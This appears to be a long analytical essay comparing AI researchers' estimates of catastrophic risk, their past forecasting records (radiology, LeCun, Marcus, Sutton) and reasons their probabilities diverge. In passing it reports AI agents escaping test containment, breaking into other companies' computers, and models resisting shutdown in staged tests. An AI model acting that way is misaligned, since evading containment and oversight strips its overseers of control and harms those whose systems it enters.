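Duvenaud, by contrast, is much closer to Hinton in annual rate than in total probability. His total of 70 to 80 per cent is seven to eight times Hinton's, but his annual rate is only one and a half to two times as high. If Hinton's annual rate of 1.05 per cent lasted from 2026 until 2100, the total would be 54 per cent.

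Hinton needn't accept that total, because the formula assumes a constant risk, and almost nobody in this debate expects one. The International AI Safety Report of early 2026 judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted, so the risk of a takeover was close to zero that year and would have to rise later. It might fall again if people build superintelligence and live safely beside it for twenty years. An annual rate is an average, so it is useful for comparing forecasts but shows little about the risk in any one year.

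The other scientists' figures can't be converted to yearly rates because they have no stated period. Bengio didn't say that his 20 per cent applied to the next ten years. The decade he mentioned in 2023 was for the arrival of human-level AI. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that in an October 2025 interview he warned of an existential threat within a decade, but without a figure. Spreading his 20 per cent over ten years would give 2.2 per cent a year, the highest rate of all, but it would combine a probability from one interview with a period from another.

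### Who changed their mind, and about what

Since 2022 the scientists' dates have moved much more than their figures.

| Scientist | Figure | Horizon | Confidence in a remedy | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | about 10% in 2023, 10–20% from 2024, 10% within a decade in 2026 | catastrophe 30–50 years away, then 10–20, then ten or less | proposes AI that cares for people, but claims no solution | the new language models |
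| Bengio | about 20% in 2023, none since | superhuman AI 20–100 years away, then 5–20 | "desperate" in early 2023, "very confident" in 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, then his own research |
| Aaronson | about 2% in 2023, 5–50% in 2026 | | | AI's mathematical results and the escapes of 2026 |
| Marcus | under 1% in May 2025, "maybe 3%" that July | not by 2030 | | Elon Musk's conduct |
| Russell | none | "quite a lot closer" in 2025 than four years earlier | thinks safe superintelligence is possible but difficult | |
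| LeCun | practically zero throughout | human-level AI in "at least a decade", or in 5–10 years | always high | no change of view |
| Ng | 1 in 10 million in 2023, none since | | | no change of view |

Goldman writes that Hinton and Bengio grew more concerned after ChatGPT's launch, while LeCun did not. GPT-4 also added to their concern. Bengio changed his forecast and went through a personal upheaval. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes being "in the process of changing my mind about something very personal". He later told Goldman that he had avoided the thought until it "exploded in my face", when he wondered whether his children would have a future.

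He already knew the arguments, having mediated between Russell and LeCun in 2019, but the language models gave him a reason to think the problem would arrive within his children's lifetime, and perhaps his own.

Bengio's second revision was in the opposite direction from his first, and he credits it to research. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was "really convinced that there is a path" and that it would not take a decade. He added that he couldn't guarantee that the companies' present methods would fail either. He also asked about the chance of a catastrophe, "is it 1% or is it 90% or is it 0.1%?", and answered, "You don't really know."

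A third change appears to be that he trusts any number less. In 2023 he multiplied several probabilities to get a single estimate. Three years later he gave no total and argued that the uncertainty itself was a reason for caution. His greater optimism about a remedy should have lowered the old 20 per cent, and the summer's escapes should have raised it again, but his statements don't give enough information to calculate the result.

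Aaronson and Marcus changed their estimates later and for other reasons. Marcus reacted to one businessman and Aaronson to the events of 2026, though part of Aaronson's increase comes from a wider definition.

Large changes in the figure alone are rare in this group but do occur elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 per cent, up from about 20 per cent two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. If both figures were for the same event, his odds rose from about 1:4 to more than 4:1, a factor of at least 16.

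LeCun, Ng, Sutton and Schmidhuber did not change their views. Long before ChatGPT, Sutton and Schmidhuber already expected machines to surpass people and were not alarmed. There is no comparable figure from Duvenaud before 2025, so it's impossible to say how much his view changed.

### When the date moves and the difficulty stays the same

ChatGPT told people a lot about how soon very capable AI might arrive and much less about how hard it would be to control. A consistent reasoner who learns only about the date should change some probabilities and leave others alone. To see which, write the risk over the next T years as

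P(catastrophe within T years) = P(superintelligence within T years) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence).

This assumes that any catastrophe would follow soon after superintelligence arrives, and that weaker AI could not cause one. Suppose the second factor stays at 20 per cent while the expected arrival date moves much closer.

| Period | Chance of arrival, old view | Risk, old view | Chance of arrival, new view | Risk, new view |
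|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 years | 50% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| ever | 95% | 19% | 95% | 19% |

The ten-year risk is now five times as high, the thirty-year risk is not quite twice as high, and the total over all time hasn't changed. This may be how Hinton could repeat a similar figure for years while growing more worried. With the numbers in the table, he could have said "10 per cent" for the risk over the next thirty years under the old view and "10 per cent" for the next ten years under the new one, though his thirty-year figure would then have risen to 18 per cent.

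Even the total over all time should probably rise, though, because earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. Suppose researchers find a reliable method of control at an average rate of 5 per cent a year, and that superintelligence without such a method leads to catastrophe 30 per cent of the time. If superintelligence arrives in 30 years, the chance that they still have no method is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent, and the risk is 0.3 × 0.22, about 7 per cent. If it arrives in 10 years, the chance is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, and the risk is about 18 per cent. The risk is higher only because researchers have 20 fewer years to solve an equally hard problem. Hinton evidently thinks the time available matters, since Constantin reports that he told The Guardian in October 2026 that people had only "a couple of years to adapt".

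Someone could still keep the total constant by making one of two assumptions. The first is that the work might speed up once the danger seems close. In this example it would have to go three times as fast, at 15 per cent a year, to give the same 7 per cent. Hinton told Kennedy that people were "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to live with superintelligence, so he can't rely much on this assumption. The second is that the lost years might have been of little use anyway. LeCun believes that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works, and if he is right, twenty years of research on the wrong design would have achieved almost nothing. Bengio thinks the danger and the remedy are both closer than he used to believe, so his total could go up or down.

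A figure should also change as time passes. If Hinton gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036, and five years pass without a catastrophe or other new evidence, his figure for that date should fall to about 5 per cent. A forecast for "within a decade" has a later end date each time it is repeated, so a 10 per cent chance stated in 2031 would cover the period to 2041.

The date when superintelligence arrives hardly affects LeCun's and Ng's estimates. If LeCun thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 per cent even after somebody builds superintelligence, then raising the chance of its arrival within thirty years from 50 to 90 per cent raises his estimate of the risk only from 0.005 to 0.009 per cent. He was therefore consistent in not reacting to ChatGPT as Bengio did. Evidence about whether people can control AI could change his estimate much more, because it bears on the 0.01 per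 cent itself. When agents escaped from their tests in 2026, Aaronson took it as a reason to reconsider, while LeCun blamed badly designed containment and kept his view.

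## How the same scientists' earlier forecasts turned out

Over the past ten years, these scientists have underestimated AI's abilities more often than overestimated them. The famous exception is Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. These forecasts were all about abilities or jobs, so they help only indirectly in judging a stated probability of catastrophe.

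When experts disagree this widely, readers may ask who was right before. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock later scored thousands of expert forecasts and found that the analysts the media liked best tended to do worse.

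| Forecast | Time allowed | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | wrong at 5 years, close at 10 for some scans |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | at once | shortage of radiologists |
| Hinton, before 2023: AI smarter than people is far away | 30 to 50 years or more | still open, but probably too slow |
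| Sutton, 2019: general methods that use more computing power win | "ultimately" | right so far |
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained on text can't learn what happens to an object on a pushed table | never | wrong by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023: language models can't become factual | never | much more accurate, but they still make things up |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | none | faster progress, with some of the old faults |

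### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now" (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he added, "It might be 10 years", but people who quote him often leave that out.

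The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, thinks Hinton was qualified to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but that his advice about training depended on many things outside his expertise.

The advice was bad. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years and that there are still too few. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in the field will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

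Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, so they still have plenty to do when software reads scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also made imaging cheaper and faster, which helped increase the number of scans.

Following Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists. If training programmes had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, and training takes five years, the last new radiologists would have arrived in 2021. Assuming that 3 per cent of radiologists leave the profession each year, the workforce would have shrunk by 2026 to 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, of its 2021 size.

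His prediction about the task was more accurate, though not within the main timeframe he gave. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested general-purpose chatbots on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 per cent.

A year later a specialised system came much closer to his forecast. *RADAR*, a paper from Alibaba's research institute and several hospitals, describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them to detect 146 kinds of finding. In a test on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists and slightly worse than the other three, all senior, according to China Youth Online's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). Radiologists who used it found about 10 per cent more of the disease present and spent 31 per cent less time on each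 case.

The comparison slightly favors the software, because a radiologist in a hospital can also use the patient's history and laboratory results. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine that AI also makes some mistakes that people wouldn't. Abdominal CT is only one part of radiology. For brain scans, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) reports a model that outperforms other AI systems, which is a less demanding standard than outperforming doctors.

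Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong, his ten-year forecast was roughly right for at least one kind of scan, and he was wrong about radiologists' jobs. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that in 2025 he admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but thought he had the direction right. Jensen Huang treats the episode as proof that all of Hinton's predictions are worthless, which is far too strong.

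Hinton appears to have erred in the opposite direction too, by underestimating how fast AI would progress. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. It is too early to score that forecast, but few people who have followed AI over the past three years would still make it.

Hinton's best forecast was that neural networks would work, and he bet his career on it when most of his colleagues thought them hopeless. He was also right that a machine could learn language without having grammar and the meanings of words built in, which many researchers thought necessary. Fortune (2026), in an extract from a book by Robert Wright, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said it worked much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let the system acquire it. Today's language models learn this way.

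### LeCun on what text can teach

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn, for example, that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, because everybody already knows it.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer such questions easily. Text doesn't have to state a fact for a model to learn it. Novels describe waiters carrying glasses on trays, and plates sliding about on ships in a storm. A model trained to predict the next word in thousands of such scenes predicts better if it learns what moves with what.

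LeCun could reply that describing a table is much easier than clearing one. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun*, he said that computers couldn't learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the way any ten-year-old can. That is a different and safer claim than the one from 2022.

In a 2023 talk he offered a mathematical argument that language models can't become reliably factual. Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on the talk, gives the formula. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

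P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer will be correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer will be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, a language model would almost never complete a long proof correctly.

LeCun found a real weakness but underestimated how much training could reduce it. The formula is correct if errors are independent and cannot be repaired. But models can detect and correct their mistakes, and developers now reward them for doing so. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to one in 100,000 tokens, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct 90 per cent of the time.

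According to a summary of his appearance on the Big Technology Podcast, he also said that language models are limited to "regurgitation and retrieval" and can't develop the ability to ask new scientific questions. The claim about retrieval doesn't fit systems that solve problems no person had solved. Whether language models can learn to ask new scientific questions is still open, because people had posed most of the famous problems that AI has solved.

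LeCun also told Fridman in 2022 that reinforcement learning would become "obsolete or useless or easy" once researchers had worked out how machines could learn good models of the world. Companies now use it far more than they did then. But researchers haven't yet worked out how machines can learn such models, at least by LeCun's own standards, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed.

His record on methods is excellent. In the mid-2000s, hand-built techniques recognised images better than his convolutional networks did, because image collections were small and computers were slow. He argued that learned methods would eventually do better, and they did once there was more data and faster hardware. For years he also argued that machines should learn mostly by filling in missing pieces of their data, without human labels. Language models learn most of what they know this way, though he underestimated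 how far the method could go with text.

### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, less than nine months before ChatGPT's release. He opened with Hinton's remarks about radiologists as an example of hype. He argued that bigger networks and more data would not produce trustworthy AI, and that researchers should combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary programs.

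Marcus had made a similar judgement about GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He called it "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and said the experiment had so far failed. Locke's hypothesis is that a mind can start blank and learn everything from experience. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that, whether or not Marcus was right, he hadn't provided evidence for this.

Marcus defended his record in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He conceded that newer models no longer failed on some of his examples, but said that the general problems, such as physical and social reasoning, remained. This may well have been true of the models of 2022. But a critic who keeps the general claim after developers fix the examples should say in advance what would count as fixing the problem, because otherwise nobody can show that he was wrong.

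Marcus made a more testable claim when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Marcus has done well against other optimists. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet that it wouldn't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's forecast as missed. Marcus was also early with a complaint that LeCun now makes. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls saying in 2019 that language models lacked a robust model of how events unfold, and he recalls LeCun playing the objection down.

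Marcus also deserves some credit for his proposed remedy. AI systems now write and run programs, or send proofs to software that checks every step, which partly matches the combination he recommended. But the neural networks inside these systems also improved enormously, and the title of his essay suggested they wouldn't.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept putting their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computers got faster, programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs.

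The essay has held up very well. The companies that spent far more on computing power got far better systems, using fairly general methods. LeCun described the same pattern to Fridman in 2022, citing speech recognition and translation.

The bitter lesson fits language models less neatly than their builders think. These models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that it was an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. The essay doesn't mention predicting human text, which turned out to be the quickest way to turn computing power into ability, so he got the principle right but didn't foresee its most important application. The word "ultimately" also makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Sutton's forecast of a one in four chance of human-like AI by 2030 has more than three years to run.

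### Which way forecasters err

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests reading "in six months" from a company leader as "in six to 18 months".

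| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones? | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most forecasters) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
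| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The researchers in the first row had all published at leading conferences. They gave a median forecast of about thirty years for an event that happened in less than two. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In radiology, for example, the software performs as well as many specialists, but the profession keeps growing.

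AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression. By early September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Hinton's on radiologists. In all four cases, the forecaster had expected too much too soon. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are usually dramatic. It leaves out less prominent forecasts, such as one that a test score would rise by ten points, however wrong they were.

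People remember the forecasts in the first table because they were bold or went wrong in an embarrassing way, and seven forecasts are too few to rank four scientists. Todd's sample is broader, but his questions are closely related. He thinks many of the forecasts failed because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't expect it to last. If so, the misses are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones, and the next surprise may not be in the same direction.

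### From progress to control

A failed forecast counts most against a p(doom) that depends on the same claim. LeCun's low estimate rests partly on what language models can't do, so his mistakes about them are a good reason to trust it less. Marcus doubts extinction by 2030 mainly because nobody has described a convincing way for AI to kill everyone, and that reason would hold even if he was wrong that deep learning was hitting a wall.

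The lesson of Hinton's radiology forecast depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen. He overlooked insurance rules, legal responsibility and the many parts of a job that outsiders don't see. These would also slow the gradual disempowerment that Duvenaud expects, but they offer much less protection against a system that acts without permission, like the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026.

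Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would be little evidence that a scientist can predict whether people will keep control of AI. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, when Ernest Rutherford, a far more famous physicist, was dismissing atomic power. Szilard was right about the physics, but nobody could infer from that whether governments would use the weapons that followed. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, but none did in war.

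The worried scientists have had a few successes in forecasting problems with controlling AI. Russell argued in 2019 that a system could resist being switched off even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving, and models have since done so in staged tests. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warned in 2023 about systems that get around their safeguards, and some did in 2026. But none of these warnings included a probability or a date. LeCun can also claim these incidents as a success, because he expected small failures that people would notice and correct.

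There is also little evidence that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to questions like these. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this skill declines on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Many estimates of AI risk take this form.

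Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Hinton is right to give a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and that a sceptic is right to give 1 per cent. If the ten years pass safely, the probability that Hinton was right falls only to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

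## Why scientists with similar expertise reach such different numbers

Most of these scientists agree that machines will one day be more capable than people. They disagree mainly about whether people will be able to control such machines, and nobody has much evidence about that. Their differences at each step of the argument also multiply, so their final probabilities are much further apart than their views on any single step.

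### Sceptical inputs in Bengio's formula

Bengio's formula from 2023 multiplies three things: the chance that affordable superhuman AI arrives within ten years (A), the chance that somebody deliberately gives it a catastrophic aim (B) or carelessly makes it dangerous (C), and the chance that existing defences fail (one minus D). The earlier example values gave about 20 per cent. A sceptic might choose 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.99 instead:

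0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) × 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.109 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 0.01 per cent.

These inputs are illustrative too, and no scientist has endorsed them.

| Part of the formula | Worried | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives (A) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Somebody misuses it or makes it dangerous (B or C) | 0.51 | 0.109 | 4.7 |
| Defences fail (1 − D) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 |
| Total risk | 20.4% | 0.0109% | about 1,870 |

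Defence affects the gap far more than the other steps. If the two people agreed about defence but still disagreed about everything else, their totals would differ by a factor of 23 instead of nearly 1,900. Small differences in confidence also change the total greatly when someone is almost certain. A sceptic who is 99.9 per cent sure that the defences will hold, instead of 99 per cent, gets a total ten times lower, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could justify one figure over the other.

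The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, did a similar exercise with different steps: AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people, takes over the important decisions, and either has the wrong goals from the start or later fails to correct them. They assigned 0.5 to every step to get near Bengio's 20 per cent. For LeCun, they assigned 0.5 to the arrival of such AI and 0.01 to every other step. The two totals again differ by a factor of nearly 1,900, but now the arrival of AI contributes nothing to the gap, while the takeover contributes a factor of 50 and the goals a factor of about 38.

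Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute these inputs to the scientists, and they know of nobody who has asked experts to estimate each step separately. A total doesn't show which steps two people disagree on, so the best evidence is what the scientists have said about each one.

### Which step each scientist disputes

| Scientist | In their words | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" | C, that careless design would make AI dangerous |
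| LeCun | "my good AI against your bad AI" | that defences would fail |
| Booch | "Super knowing is very different than super doing" | that a clever system could get enough power to beat the defences |
| Marcus | "Extinction? I don't know" | that a disaster would kill everyone |
| Sutton | "I think it would be OK" | that humanity's replacement would have to be a catastrophe |

Ng's low estimates dispute both C and the failure of defences, while Brooks disputes A.

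Hardly any of the sceptics rely on B being low. LeCun talks about "the bad guys" and Ng discusses terrorists, but both expect such people to lose. The sceptics also disagree with each other. LeCun is trying to build human-level AI, and his argument would still hold if Brooks were wrong about when it will arrive. Refuting one sceptic's argument therefore does little to weaken the others.

The worried scientists don't all use the same steps either. Duvenaud fears a gradual loss of control that could happen without B or C, so someone who feared only that would get zero from Bengio's formula.

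### Ordinary researchers disagree too

Surveys show a wide spread of estimates among less famous scientists too, so unusually strong opinions among the famous ones who give interviews are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The largest survey, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For extinction within 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent.

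The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. For example, five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent would have this same median of 5 per cent and mean of 16.2 per cent. Quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound more worried than they are, while the median alone doesn't show that some are very worried.

Estimates also varied with the wording of the question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey asked about the risk in several ways, so two scientists' numbers may differ partly because they were asked different questions.

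Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5 per cent from the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, they ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and their question included the word "unimpeded". They also answered more than two years later, when AI was much more capable. Their answers aren't evidence that experts have become three times as worried.

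For a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Participants said how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew eight technical terms. Two thirds were academics. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The 10 per cent response rate makes the survey's percentages rough, but it can still show which opinions tend to occur together.

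### Expected dates

Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away has little reason to worry about it. This explains Brooks's position, which seems to have been common among researchers until recently. Field's survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. In that survey, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought existing methods could produce it. They answered before AI began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, and many would presumably answer differently today.

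Predicted dates for AI's arrival don't explain the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio, though, because their ranges overlap. Even a sceptic who became certain that AI would arrive in time would get a total of only 0.1 per cent from the formula.

Differences in when scientists expect advanced AI to arrive are probably not the main cause of their disagreement, because neither LeCun nor Ng, both sceptics, has raised his figure as AI has improved. Expectations about timing better explain why Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT.

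### Tool or agent

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that others exaggerate catastrophic risks, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophes. Overall, 37 per cent agreed with the statement about tools and 51 per cent with the one about self-preservation.

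The laureates seem to picture AI differently. LeCun compares it to jet engines, while Hinton told The Guardian that people are "creating alien beings", as Constantin reports. LeCun's comparison suggests a machine whose faults engineers can repair, while Hinton's suggests something that could make its own plans and would not be fixed by a mechanical adjustment.

People can easily turn a tool into an agent. In his FAQ on catastrophic risks, Bengio points to Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that gave a chatbot goals and let it work towards them by itself. LeCun wants to build systems that plan their actions, and he expects them to keep the goals that people give them. Hinton and Bengio doubt that they will.

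Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

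The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated only weakly supports Field's explanation. It was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. And unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain LeCun's view, because he debated instrumental subgoals with Russell at length in 2019. Bengio took part in the same exchange and remained fairly unworried for another three years.

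### Arguments rarely change minds

Field also tested whether reading an argument would change how concerned people were. The survey randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: one by Russell, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or, for comparison, a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading is not much time to change an opinion formed over a career. The survey could also easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text.

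A public debate also shifted audience opinion only slightly. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

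The vote is weak evidence of the probabilities listeners would give. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could have supported the motion because they considered that a threat, while someone who put it at 5 per cent could have rejected the motion because they considered that low. LeCun and Mitchell also have different reasons for doubt, so a listener could have voted with them while agreeing with only one.

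### Trust in engineers and institutions

The defence step is partly a judgement about how well people deal with dangerous technology. LeCun points to aviation, where engineers fixed one fault after another. The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ makes a similar point by asking whether anyone could have written safety rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replied that AI was well past that stage, with 100 million people using ChatGPT. He added that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, long before anybody knew what form it would take. He thinks governments have to start early because they adapt slowly.

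The sceptic also points out that humanity has survived plenty of dangerous technologies. Bengio answers that survival is "a low bar", since some of these technologies did enormous harm and there were close calls. He also notes that society built its protections, such as those against crime, to stop humans, and they may not stop something more intelligent.

To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all of twenty serious attempts, defences must stop each one with a probability of 99.95 per cent if the outcomes are independent. But if good AI generally beats bad AI, success against one attempt makes success against the next more likely, and the 99 per cent is simply confidence that this rule holds. LeCun seems to think this way. The rule could also be false, in which case the defences would fail repeatedly.

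LeCun has a low opinion of the engineers building today's most powerful systems, and told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. That criticism fits his view that better engineering would solve the problem, but it makes 99 per cent confidence that the problem will be solved harder to justify. He may expect better engineers to take over in time, or think that today's systems are too limited for their builders' shortcomings to matter much.

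### Starting points and the burden of proof

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so anyone estimating the chance of one has to decide what to compare it with. Someone who sees AI as one more technology will note that no technology has wiped out humanity so far. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of something that has not happened in n cases at 1/(n + 2). By this rule, the chance that the next major technology is fatal is about 1 per cent if people have adopted 100 of them, and about 0.01 per cent if they have adopted 10,000. The estimate therefore depends on how technologies are counted, such as whether a steam engine and a locomotive are one technology or two. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe it if a technology had wiped out humanity.

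Hinton's comparison with a baby and its mother suggests a much higher probability than the comparison with past technologies does, and no experiment can show which one to use.

People with such different starting points converge only slowly, even when they see the same evidence. Suppose two scientists learn something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A scientist who started at 50 per cent should move to about 91 per cent, and one who started at 0.01 per cent should move to about 0.1 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, the second scientist would need evidence about 1,100 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe as in the other.

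The two camps also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Russell wants developers to show that their systems are safe, while Marcus and Ng want people who fear catastrophe to explain how AI would kill everyone. A burden of proof is a rule for acting when nobody knows the answer, so it shouldn't affect anyone's probability, but it can easily affect what they say in public. Those who put the burden on the worried may treat an unproved danger as practically zero, while those who put it on developers may treat a lack of proof of safety as evidence of danger.

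Bengio's 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes two physicists who disagreed about what caution required. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could have agreed on the 10 per cent and still given opposite advice, because Fermi was cautious about what to claim and Szilard about what might go wrong. Fermi himself achieved the chain reaction three years later, but people remember this warning because it came true, so it doesn't show that 10 per cent warnings usually do.

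### Values

Scientists' values directly affect their p(doom) when they determine which outcomes count as doom. Sutton, for example, could accept succession by AI. People who give the same probability can also disagree about policy because their values differ. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with a realistic dislike of risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. But if there is no limit to how much better life can get, the benefits of growth can outweigh that risk.

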